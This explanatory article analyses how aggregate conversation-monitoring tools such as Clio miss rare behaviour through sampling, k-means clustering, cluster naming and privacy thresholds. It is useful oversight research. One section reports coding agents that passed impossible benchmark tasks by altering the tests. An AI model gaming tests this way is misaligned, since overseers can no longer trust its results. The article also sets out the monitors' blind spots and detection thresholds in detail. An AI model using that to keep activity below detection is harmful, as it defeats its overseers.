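# What aggregate analysis of AI conversations misses: rare and hidden behaviours

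## How does aggregate conversation analysis work?

Aggregate conversation analysis is a method for studying how people use an AI system without reading their conversations one by one. A language model summarises every conversation in a large sample, software groups similar summaries, and analysts look at the groups and their sizes. AI companies publish statistics from these analyses on what people do with chatbots, and they can use the same tools to look for misuse. Anything the method misses is also missing from those statistics, and the company itself may not know about it.

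Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the first full public description of aggregate conversation analysis. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the system of the same name works and includes its prompts. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues acknowledge that other groups had already built tools that cluster and summarise ordinary text, and that one team had sorted 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot into 25 categories. *Clio* was the first account of a company doing this to millions of conversations with its own assistant.

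A provider stores most of these conversations, but Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons not to have its staff read them. People tell chatbots private things about themselves and their employers. Reviewers would face repetitive and sometimes distressing material. Users also send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read.

Safety is another reason to analyse conversations in aggregate. Before a release, companies test a model for dangers they already have in mind, and these tests cannot reveal a use that nobody imagined. In its launch post for Clio, Anthropic contrasts such "top-down" testing with bottom-up discovery, where the categories come from the traffic itself. For example, the thousands of groups in the 2024 data included one of people who had Claude run their tabletop role-playing games and another about modelling traffic flow.

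### From a conversation to a cluster

An analysis starts with a random sample of conversations. For their overview of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, Tamkin and colleagues drew one million conversations from 17 to 24 October 2024. In some of the paper's analyses they sampled conversations directly, which gives each one the same chance of selection. In others they sampled single replies by the model and then kept one entry per conversation, which favours long conversations because one with forty replies has roughly forty chances of being selected. Analysts can also narrow the sample first by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used such a filter to keep only conversations that touched on politics or voting.

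Next, the system extracts facets, which are questions it answers for every conversation, such as what task the user wants done, which language they write in, or how worrying the exchange is on a scale of 1 to 5. Ordinary code can handle some facets, such as the number of turns. For the rest, a small model reads the transcript and answers. The designers limit free-text answers to two sentences and tell the model to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns.

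An example from the paper shows what this does to a conversation. It comes from WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations that researchers gathered by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A user asks why their crew in Jailbreak, a game on the Roblox platform, would want to play ranked three-against-three matches while the top crews are online, compared with when they aren't. The user adds, mockingly, that they don't want generic stuff about skill improvement. Clio summarises this as a request for reasons why the user's crew might play ranked matches against top crews, beyond generic skill improvement. The summary is fair, but it omits the comparison between the two situations, which was the point of the question. It also keeps the game's name, despite the rule against proper nouns. The later grouping and naming steps use only this one-sentence summary and don't return to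 the conversation.

To compare summaries, the system converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in Clio) that act as coordinates, with similar meanings placed close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the summaries into clusters, which are groups with similar meanings. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k provisional centres, assigns every summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between the summaries and their centres, though the algorithm may not find the best division. It assigns every summary to exactly one cluster, even if the summary has little in common with the others there.

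Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a continuum that k-means cuts into neighbourhoods, and they don't claim that the resulting borders are natural. They keep their values of k secret because someone who knew them could estimate how much coordinated activity would stay too small to form its own cluster. However, the paper indicates the scale with a cost estimate of $48.81 for a whole run, which assumes 100,000 conversations in 1,000 clusters of about 100 each.

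A larger model then writes a title of at most ten words and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It works from 50 summaries drawn at random from inside the cluster and, for contrast, 50 from just outside it. In a cluster of several hundred conversations, most aren't sampled and so have no influence on the title. The Roblox question was in a cluster titled "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings".

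Since a run can produce thousands of clusters, the last step arranges them in a hierarchy. The system embeds the titles and descriptions, splits them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, and has a model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. The model merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to its best-fitting parent and renames the parents to match their contents. Each level is smaller than the one below by a constant factor, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top has 100 in the middle. The Roblox question falls under "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies" at the middle level and "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment" at the top. An analyst who looked only at the top level could not tell that anyone had asked about a game. Two of the paper's other examples, a question about metaphysics and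 one about graphics-card use when training a language model, share the top-level category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

Analysts browse the resulting clusters as a tree or a map and can colour them by a second facet. Tamkin and colleagues compared clusters across languages and noticed that conversations in Japanese dealt with elderly care more often than average. The pipeline seems to work well for broad patterns like this, since it recovered the right top-level category 94% of the time on synthetic conversations with known topics.

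### The four privacy layers

Clio has four privacy safeguards. First, the model that summarises the conversations is told to leave out private details. Second, after clustering, the system discards any cluster below the aggregation threshold, a minimum number of conversations and of distinct accounts, so one busy user cannot fill a cluster alone. Third, the model that names the clusters is also told to omit private information. Fourth, another model rates each title and description from 1 (the text could identify an individual) to 5 (it identifies nobody), and the system drops clusters that contain private information.

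Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information (a score of 1 or 2), compared with about 1.5% of the summaries, and no cluster description scored 3 or below. A model also did this scoring, but it was right 98% of the time on a test set the team built to be hard. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of how private information might leak from Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of the threshold.

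These safeguards do not mathematically guarantee privacy. Differential privacy would guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any output. Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply to rich text descriptions, so they relied on testing instead. *Urania* (2025) presents a differentially private alternative and notes that earlier systems for clustering conversations lacked any formal guarantee.

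The four layers apply to research runs, which lead to published statistics. Anthropic states on its privacy help page that employees have no access to raw conversations for these uses. But in safety investigations, Anthropic drops the thresholds and the audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to the accounts behind it. The published results exclude business customers.

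### Anthropic Insights and the outside researchers

Anthropic soon applied the tool to economics. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) matched over four million Claude.ai conversations to occupational tasks listed in a US government database, and found that software development and writing made up nearly half of all use. Anthropic later studied about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent (a model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code).

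Anthropic also changed how it samples conversations for its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and work. Earlier editions each relied on a seven-day sample. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a portion of conversations every day and added a classifier that labels what each conversation produced, such as a recipe or a piece of software. In the same edition, the company acknowledges that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture" how people use AI, now that so many sessions are long tasks for agents.

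Until February 2026, only Anthropic's staff had chosen the questions. That month the company began a pilot with three outside groups, using the same tool under a new name, Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. A Stanford laboratory asked how people divide work between themselves and Claude. An Oxford laboratory is studying how people feel while using Claude, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is estimating how much time coding agents save.

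Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the procedure. Each group of researchers wrote facets, which are questions for Claude to answer about each conversation. The system clustered the answers to open-ended questions and only counted the answers to multiple-choice and numeric ones. The groups tested their facets on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the actual conversations, and revised them. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the final versions on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026. Its staff checked every cluster by hand before passing on the results, which the researchers had about 60 days to analyse.

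The groups were free to publish findings that Anthropic would not like. By contract, the company could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules. Still, Anthropic chose groups it already knew, paid for the runs and carried them out itself.

The Stanford study best shows what researchers can ask and what they get back. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations using 17 facets, including how much harm a mistake in the task could do, how far the user stayed in charge, and whether the conversation hit "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user down. They received 891 clusters, each with a description, its size, and tables showing how its conversations were distributed over the other facets. They could report, for example, that the human led and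 the AI assisted in 72% of conversations. They could not open any of the conversations, and they acknowledge that they cannot examine how individual conversations unfold.

The reliability of such percentages depends on how well Claude answers the questions. Shao and colleagues tested each facet on ten WildChat conversations. At first Claude agreed with the human labels 56% of the time, and the team reworded the prompts until agreement on those conversations reached 100%. This is weak evidence of accuracy because they tuned and scored on the same examples, and even ten fresh conversations without a mistake would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26% (at 95% confidence). They also confirmed, on 10,000 WildChat conversations, that the answers for most facets were spread over several categories. This shows that a facet separates conversations, but not that it separates them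 correctly, since random labels would also be spread out.

The wording of a question can push conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and Anthropic notes that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. WildChat is an imperfect place to test questions because its users lean towards casual and creative requests, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic. In the Oxford study, Anthropic removed one facet because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had spoiled the results.

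In its guidance to the researchers, Anthropic warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if a facet is a question about what went wrong and "nothing" isn't an available answer. Claude also tends to assume the worst in its descriptions, partly because the naming prompt favours titles that clearly describe harm, so ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one cluster, although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. Anthropic therefore advises against using open-ended clusters to measure prevalence, the share of conversations in which a behaviour occurs, and recommends fixed categories instead.

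Fixed categories don't guarantee accurate results, though. The accuracy figures in the 2024 paper are for facets about a conversation's topic, and Anthropic warns against citing them for facets that require judging the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. Shao and colleagues report friction in 49.7% of conversations, and identifying friction partly means judging how well the model did. Their figure may well be about right, but the 94% accuracy in the synthetic test isn't evidence for it.

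Before sharing results with the researchers, Anthropic also redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.4% of the open-ended clusters it reviewed in each study, which accounted for 3% to 4.3% of conversations. It says it shared most descriptions of misuse and withheld only those that revealed how users got around its safeguards. Shao and colleagues describe the filter more broadly, saying it removed conversations that violated the usage policies. Under either description, successful attempts to defeat the safeguards are among the behaviours outside researchers are least likely to see.

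Anthropic also gave the published clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" in future studies.

### The limits that Clio's authors list

Tamkin and colleagues divide the weaknesses of their method into two kinds. Some are operational, and better models might reduce them. The summarising model can invent things or miss sarcasm and slang. Clustering can go wrong, especially with rare or unusual topics, and a broad cluster title can hide an important subtopic.

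The Clio paper regards other limits as built in. Clio cannot establish what a user really intends, particularly if someone spreads a harmful project over requests to different models. It covers conversations but not what people do afterwards, and its privacy safeguards remove detail. Results from Claude.ai may not hold for other AI systems. Because Clio only finds patterns that recur across many conversations, the paper calls it "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse. The paper adds that Clio cannot conclusively prove that a behaviour is absent, since errors in the pipeline or deliberate evasion could leave harmful activity undetected.

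## How rare must a behaviour be to disappear in sampling and clustering?

A rare behaviour can disappear from an aggregate analysis in three ways, even before any privacy threshold applies. The random sample may contain no cases of it. If it does, clustering can put them among ordinary conversations. The model that names the clusters can then leave the behaviour out of the titles, which may be all an analyst reads. We can calculate the loss from sampling with simple probability. The losses from clustering and naming depend on the system's design, and we can learn much less about them from the published tests.

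### Sampling

Let p be the prevalence of a behaviour. A randomly chosen conversation is free of it with probability 1 − p, so a sample of n independently drawn conversations contains no cases with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to e^(−np), where np is the expected number of cases.

The table applies the formula to a sample of one million conversations, the size of Clio's overview of Claude.ai.

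| Prevalence | Expected cases in the sample | Chance of no case | Expected cases in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | practically zero | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% | 100 |

Sampling is no obstacle to finding a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations. At one in a million, about 37% of samples contain no case, and another 37% contain exactly one.

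The same formula shows what an analyst can conclude from a sample with no cases. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n random conversations contain no cases, then at 95% confidence the prevalence could be anything up to about 3/n, because a higher prevalence would produce at least one case in more than 95% of such samples.

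For a million conversations the limit is three in a million. A provider with 100 million conversations could find no case in a sample that size and still have about 300 in its traffic. The limit is higher for smaller samples. For the 500,000 conversations Tamkin and colleagues used to study Anthropic's safety classifiers, it is 600 cases in 100 million. For the roughly 250,000 conversations that each outside group received in 2026, it is 1,200. Missing that many cases would hardly affect a study of what people generally do with chatbots, but it matters a great deal if a single case could be someone getting real help with a weapon.

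The rule of three also assumes a random sample of the traffic in question. Clio's overview covered only eight days in October 2024, so it can't rule out a behaviour that began in November. For their comparison of languages, Tamkin and colleagues sampled single replies, which makes behaviours that appear only after many turns easier to catch and those that occur in short exchanges harder.

Finally, the rule assumes that someone would recognise a case if the sample contained one. In aggregate analysis nobody reads the sampled conversations, so recognition depends on how the case is clustered and how its cluster is named.

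### Absorption into ordinary clusters

K-means puts every conversation in a cluster, even a rare case that fits poorly. *Urania* also uses k-means, so the problem isn't specific to Anthropic's system.

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations and a sample of a million contains ten cases. Suppose also that the system sorts the sample into 10,000 clusters of about 100 conversations each, the cluster size Tamkin and colleagues assume in their cost estimate. If the ten cases concern different subjects, they will almost certainly end up in ten different clusters, each alongside about 99 ordinary conversations.

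Cases that resemble each other are more likely to stay together, but k-means tends to make clusters of similar size even when the true groups differ greatly in size. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) calls this the "uniform effect". *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, explains that the centre of a small group gradually moves into the area occupied by a large one as the algorithm repeats its steps.

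K-means may not give a rare behaviour its own cluster because it minimises the total squared distance between summaries and their cluster centres. Suppose 100 ordinary summaries are spread along a line in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one unusual summary lies far from them. With two centres, k-means can give one to the unusual summary or use both to divide the ordinary group in half, which brings 100 summaries a little closer to a centre. Dividing the ordinary group gives the smaller total unless the unusual summary is more than about nine standard deviations from the middle of the group. Ten near-identical unusual summaries would get their own centre at less than half that distance. These figures don't carry over to Clio, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions. A summary can be unusual in many of them at once, so giving it a separate centre can reduce the total by more.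 But k-means still trades a small improvement for many summaries against a large one for a few.

Experiments confirm that unequal groups are harder to recover. In simulations with three groups, *Individual-heterogeneous sub-Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026) found that k-means made fewer errors as the groups became more equal in size. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Real-world Scenario*, studied 150 types of request to dialogue systems. Their best method grouped 95.6% of requests correctly when all types were equally common in the training data, and 82.4% when the most common type was ten times as frequent as the rarest. Their methods also had the advantage, which Clio lacks, of learning from some labelled examples. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations is far rarer than anything the study tested.

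However, k-means can isolate small groups if it makes enough clusters. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) gives an example with three groups of unequal size. With six clusters, k-means detected the small groups correctly and split the large one into four pieces. Clio makes thousands of clusters, so it may well separate many small topics that a run with 20 clusters would lose.

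How much this helps depends on the behaviour's prevalence, p. A sample of n conversations contains about pn cases, and if the sample is divided into k clusters, the average cluster holds n/k conversations. The cases could therefore fill about pk average clusters. With 10,000 clusters, a behaviour with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 could fill one average cluster, and a behaviour ten times rarer could fill only a tenth of one. Because pk doesn't depend on the sample size, a larger sample doesn't help with absorption unless the analyst also raises k.

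Raising k can produce too many clusters for anyone to read. The 2017 paper cites a proposal to use one cluster for every four items, which would mean 250,000 clusters for a million conversations. Clio would have to merge them into broader categories, and the rare cases could disappear there instead. In research runs, the smallest clusters would also fall below the aggregation threshold.

### How naming hides a minority

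Suppose a cluster of 100 conversations contains one rare case. Since Clio's naming model reads only 50 of the summaries, there is a 50% chance that it never reads the rare one. In a cluster of 500 the chance rises to 90%.

Even if the model reads the rare summary, it is one of 50, and the prompt's instruction is to choose a name "reflective of most of the statements (rather than reflecting only one or two)". A model that follows this instruction will leave the rare case out. The prompt also includes an instruction to describe harmful topics specifically, which helps when harm is a cluster's main subject but is no reason to name a cluster after a single member.

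In the earlier example, with ten cases in ten different clusters of 100, the naming model reads about five of the ten and should mention none of them. If all ten are in the same cluster, it reads about five among 50 summaries, far from "most". The behaviour would need to make up roughly half of the cluster to determine the title. With clusters of 100 in a sample of a million, that is about 50 cases, or a prevalence of 1 in 20,000, and k-means would have to put them all in the same cluster.

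A behaviour spread across many subjects can be much more common than this and still be missing from the cluster titles. If a model invented a source in 1% of conversations, evenly across subjects, a sample of a million would contain 10,000 cases, about one per cluster. If the summaries mentioned only the subject, no title would mention invented sources.

Research on summarising opinions suggests that language models also neglect minority views when nobody tells them to describe the majority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two public questions and asked participants whether they considered their view a minority one. Every model represented the views that participants considered minority ones less well than the others. Summarising opinions is a different task from naming a cluster, and these minorities were much larger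 than one in 100.

Summaries can also add details that are missing from the conversations. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) gives the example of a cluster of complaints about a crashing app. The generated summary describes crashes on Android, although the quoted complaints don't mention Android. An unusual detail in a cluster description is therefore worth checking, but it doesn't prove that such conversations exist.

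Analysts can also look at other features of a cluster, such as how worrying its conversations are on a scale of 1 to 5, but averages hide rare cases too. If one conversation in 100 scores 5 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.04. Tamkin and colleagues plotted clusters by average concern score and left out those below 1.75 to keep the chart readable. A cluster of 100 conversations would need 19 that score 5 to appear on the chart if the rest scored 1.

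### What Clio's accuracy tests measured

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio by hand and with synthetic data. In the manual review, they compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main failure was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests. The model usually kept the more harmful requests, so these omissions are less of a problem for finding misuse.

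The team also checked 5,904 cluster assignments in 183 clusters. Titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters made from random conversations and 96% of those made from conversations that safety systems had flagged. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. That error rate is low for a study of common uses, but a typical cluster of 100 conversations with an accurate title would still contain about three that don't fit, and a rare case could easily be one of them.

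The 94% accuracy figure comes from the test with synthetic data. The team had Claude write 19,476 ordinary conversations in 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and 19,488 concerning ones in 18 categories, such as questions about making illegal drugs. Clio summarised and clustered them without access to the categories. The team then gave Clio the list of true categories and had it assign each cluster to the best match. Clio put 94% of the ordinary conversations and 84% of the concerning ones in the right category.

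Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons for the lower figure. Claude was evasive about harmful topics when it wrote the conversations and when it analysed them. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

We can't infer much about rare behaviour from either figure, because each category had about a thousand conversations, or roughly 5% of the data. That is 500 times the prevalence of a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations. Overall accuracy would barely change if Clio missed a rare category completely. If the team had added ten conversations on a 21st topic and Clio had lost them all, its accuracy would have fallen by about 0.05 percentage points.

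Giving Clio the true categories also made the task easier than having to discover them. In a second test, where Clio had to create the categories itself, most of the results were sensible, but it put a significant fraction of the geopolitics questions in a cluster called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". If a topic with about a thousand conversations can be partly hidden by such a title, a topic with ten is at greater risk.

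The missing number is recall, the share of true cases that the method finds, and it also changes the rule of three. If an analysis finds only a fraction r of the cases in its sample, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − rp)^n, where p is the behaviour's true rate, and the upper limit on p becomes 3/(rn). With a recall of 10%, seeing no cases in a million conversations is compatible with up to about 3,000 cases in 100 million, instead of 300.

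A newer system has a similar gap in its evaluation. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Google that replaces k-means with a language model. The model extracts keywords from each conversation, proposes topics from the most frequent keywords, and assigns the conversations to those topics. Rare keywords may never reach the step that proposes topics. However, the model can leave a conversation unassigned if it fits none of the topics, and the system then looks for new topics among the leftovers, which might recover some rare cases. But the quality measures the paper describes assess the grouping as a whole, for example by testing whether a model can identify the one conversation that comes from a different cluster. They don't count how many conversations on a rare topic the system recovers.

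### Experiments with planted or known cases

The direct way to measure recall is to plant known cases in a collection of conversations and count how many appear in the output. To study privacy, *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiable strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, grouped the conversations into 54 clusters with k-means, and checked whether the strings appeared in the cluster summaries.

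He used summaries that quote example conversations, since these are the most likely to leak. Of 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had summaries that revealed at least one, which is a terrible result for privacy. But only 51 of the 1,835 planted instances (2.8%) appeared in a summary, so an analyst looking for a particular case would usually miss it, even though these summaries quoted conversations word for word, which Clio's are not meant to do.

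This experiment doesn't measure Clio's recall for rare behaviour. Mehta planted strings in about 60% of conversations, so they were common, and they were incidental details, not topics. He also grouped conversations by their words rather than by summaries of their meaning. Still, the experiment shows that cluster summaries can expose some private details in nearly every cluster while omitting almost all the individual cases.

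*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses the problem of finding unexpected behaviour more directly. It studies more than 63,000 actions by coding agents, mostly commands they ran. Some of the agents cheated. For instance, the tasks in one benchmark were impossible to solve honestly, and agents passed by altering the tests.

Hodoscope summarises each action, embeds the summaries and places them on a two-dimensional map. It then compares two groups, such as two models on the same tasks, and highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the other. A human reviewer reads actions from those areas. To measure the benefit, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules for recognising the known forms of cheating and counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first case.

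On the impossible tasks, 1.1% of actions were cheating. A reviewer using Hodoscope reached the first case after 4 actions on average, compared with 91 under random sampling. In another test, 2.0% of actions consulted a project's change history, which contained the answers. Finding the first of these took 3 actions with Hodoscope and 29 with random sampling. Zhong and colleagues also used the tool to find what they say was a previously unknown flaw in a benchmark called Commit0.

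These results are good evidence that comparing groups can reveal a small pattern nobody specified in advance. A provider might similarly compare traffic before and after it releases a new model. However, a rate of 1.1% is 110 times as high as 1 in 10,000, and the method loses much of its advantage when both groups misbehave equally often. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour seen in a single agent run may not form a visible cluster. Their reviewers could also open individual actions, unlike analysts in Anthropic's research runs.

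### Algorithms that leave outliers unassigned

K-means forces every conversation into a cluster. HDBSCAN, a common alternative, finds dense regions separated by sparser ones and labels the points outside them as noise. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) used it on conversations between users and language models because it avoids forced assignments.

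HDBSCAN often labels far too much as noise. *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (2026) reports that in some settings it labelled 49% of documents as noise, and in one case nearly 74%. The clusters it did form merged many of the true categories, and k-means did better. The paper suggests that the documents form a continuum without clear gaps. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations the same way, and they say that k-means worked surprisingly well compared with the alternatives they tried.

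Researchers adjust the settings to avoid these problems, but their adjustments tend to make rare topics harder to find. The BERTopic study set the minimum cluster size well above the default to keep its topics broad. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about the hidden instructions that companies give to chatbots, tuned its clustering to keep noise below 15%. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, moved outliers into existing clusters because many seemed close in meaning. This makes sense for a survey of topics, but it means that larger clusters again absorb rare topics.

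Setting outliers aside helps only if someone can search them. Suppose an algorithm leaves 15% of a million conversations unassigned, and all ten cases of a rare behaviour are among them. Those 150,000 conversations contain one case per 15,000, about seven times the rate in all traffic, but a reviewer would still have to read thousands of them to find a case. If the algorithm leaves half the conversations unassigned, the rate is at most twice that in all traffic.

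HDBSCAN also did worse than Hodoscope in Zhong and colleagues' comparison. They fitted it to the comparison groups and looked for actions outside the resulting clusters, using the known answers to choose the best cluster size for each test. On the impossible tasks, it found the first case after 20 actions, compared with four for Hodoscope. In the change-history test it took 87, three times as many as random sampling. They suggest this is because HDBSCAN finds actions that are unusual for any reason, while the cheating was a repeated pattern, common in one group and absent from the others.

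### Narrowing the sample or changing the question

One defence of aggregate analysis is that these calculations assume a general run. An analyst who is worried about a particular behaviour can apply Clio's yes-or-no filter before clustering, which can make that behaviour common among the conversations that remain.

If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, ten million conversations contain 100 cases. A filter that passes 90% of the true cases and 1% of everything else would leave about 100,000 conversations, 90 of them true cases, raising the prevalence to about 1 in 1,100. If those conversations were grouped into 1,000 clusters of 100, the 90 cases could fill most of one cluster and determine its title. Without the filter, there would be 100,000 clusters of the same size.

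The filter has to read all ten million conversations for this to work. If it starts from a random sample of one million, which contains ten cases, it can pass only about nine, and they are still a small minority in a cluster of 100. The analyst would then have to make the clusters smaller. Having the small model read all ten million conversations once would cost only roughly $3,250, at the 2024 prices and average conversation length in Tamkin and colleagues' cost estimate.

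Anthropic used such filters when it expected new risks but didn't know what form they would take. After it released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, it ran Clio on conversations where Claude used this ability. The filtered runs before that year's US elections produced mostly harmless clusters, but some led to further runs, a limited manual review and the removal of accounts. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

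In both cases the analysts only had to choose the area and could use the clusters to see what was happening in it, which keeps part of the advantage of bottom-up discovery. But any case that the filter rejects is left out of the rest of the run, and a harmful use in an area that nobody thought to examine remains as rare as before.

A different facet can help with behaviours that occur across many subjects. Grouping conversations by the user's task leaves the invented sources from the earlier example scattered among thousands of topics. If the question for each conversation is instead whether the model made a factual claim it couldn't support, and what kind, conversations about law and cooking can have similar answers and join the same cluster. Researchers have used targeted questions like this to find rare conversations in which Claude may have disempowered its users.

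A behaviour that is invisible in a general run can form its own cluster with the right filter or facet. This requires the analyst to suspect that kind of behaviour first, and the model to detect it in a single conversation.

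## Why do privacy thresholds hide what a few people do?

Even if a rare behaviour forms its own cluster, a research run deletes the cluster when too few people are in it. Unlike the accidental loss of rare cases in sampling and clustering, this removal is deliberate, because a pattern that only a few people share can help someone work out who they are. Anthropic gives this reason for Clio's aggregation threshold, explaining that low-frequency topics might be specific to individuals.

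A description can expose people without naming them. Tamkin and colleagues treat information as private if it could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Anthropic's 2026 list of privacy harms it tries to prevent includes learning something sensitive about the members of a single local religious congregation. How large a group must be to protect its members depends on the subject. Anthropic is much less worried about narrowing a cluster down to twenty real people if they like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship.

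However, a privacy threshold is based only on the number of people in a group, so it applies equally to four people with a rare disease and four people trying to make a poison.

### How many people it takes to reach a threshold

Suppose a cluster needs conversations from at least 10 accounts. Suppose also that 300 people, with one account each, show some behaviour, and that the provider samples 1% of accounts. On average, three of the 300 will be in the sample. The actual number follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of getting at least 10 is

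1 − Σ C(300, i) × 0.01^i × 0.99^(300−i), summed over i = 0 to 9,

which is about 0.1%. In 999 out of 1,000 such analyses, the threshold would hide a behaviour that 300 people share.

The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds, still with a 1% sample.

| Minimum accounts | Chance that 300 people reach it | People needed for a 50% chance | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
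| 5 | 18% | 470 | 900 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 970 | 1,600 |
| 50 | practically zero | 5,000 | 6,200 |

The number of people needed to reach a threshold is roughly the threshold divided by the sampling rate. A minimum of 10 in a 1% sample means about 1,000 people in the full traffic. A larger sample lowers that number. If the provider sampled 5% of accounts, the 300 people would reach the threshold of 10 about 94% of the time.

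These figures assume that clustering puts all the cases together. If it splits the 300 people evenly between two clusters, the chance that either cluster reaches 10 accounts falls below 1 in 100,000. The cases could instead end up in a large ordinary cluster, which would pass the threshold under a title that doesn't mention them. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to pass on their own, so a published cluster may combine separate activities.

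Filtering the conversations first can keep a rare behaviour from being absorbed into ordinary clusters, but it doesn't help the behaviour meet the privacy threshold. The filter makes the behaviour more common among the remaining conversations, while the number of accounts showing it stays the same unless the analyst also searches more traffic.

### Published thresholds

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the first paper of Anthropic's Economic Index, uses a sample of one million conversations and counts a work task only if it appears in at least 15 of them, from at least five accounts. A task that occurs on average in 15 of every million conversations, or about 1 in 67,000, has only a slightly better than even chance of reaching the 15-conversation minimum.

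The paper reports that about 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% for at least three quarters. These percentages depend on the minimum number of conversations a task needs to be counted. A task with 14 conversations counts as unused, just like a task with none, so a lower minimum could only have raised the percentages. The minimum matters little for the paper's main conclusion that software and writing dominate, but it means a task's absence from the results isn't evidence that nobody used Claude for it.

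Anthropic published no minimum for its 2026 pilot with outside researchers. It plans to raise the minimum substantially, which could hide significant behaviours as well as trivial ones. In the table, raising the minimum from 5 accounts to 50 increases the number of people needed for an even chance of meeting it from 470 to 5,000.

The threshold also applies to combinations of results, such as the number of conversations in a cluster about legal advice that involved severe frustration. If too few accounts fit both descriptions, Anthropic withholds the number. The fixed categories that Anthropic recommends for measuring prevalence can therefore hide rare cases too, although a reader can sometimes recover a missing count by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, with 70% showing low frustration and 29% medium. The remaining conversation must have shown high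 frustration, but the researcher learns nothing about what happened in it.

### One customer with many conversations

Because the minimum applies to accounts as well as conversations, one very active customer can be missing from the results. Suppose one account has 50,000 conversations and the provider samples 1% of all conversations. The sample will include about 500 of that account's conversations, enough to fill five clusters of 100. The system deletes all five because each contains only one account. But 15 conversations from five unrelated people would have met the minimum in the Economic Index paper.

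This rule is reasonable because a cluster filled by one account describes one person's activity. But the harm someone does can depend on volume, so a single account that writes 50,000 fraudulent messages may do more damage than hundreds of people who each write one.

The 500 conversations might instead join a cluster that also contains 100 conversations from other people. The cluster then passes the threshold, and its 600 conversations make the subject look popular. A reader who sees only that total can't tell that most of them came from one customer. Counting accounts as well would show that far fewer people were involved. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* reports similar results whether it counts conversations or accounts. That is reassuring for broad categories of work, but a small cluster could still be distorted.

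### The limit under differential privacy

A designer can change a threshold, but every method of analysis that guarantees differential privacy is limited in what it can detect.

Let f be the false-report rate, meaning the chance that an analysis reports a behaviour when nobody in the data shows it. Now add one person who does. The definition of differential privacy requires that

P(report with that person) ≤ e^ε × f + δ.

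Here ε (epsilon) controls how much one person's data can change the probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, often less than one in a million. With ε = 1, f = 0.1% and a negligible δ, the chance of reporting the behaviour is at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, so the analysis would miss this person at least 99.7% of the time.

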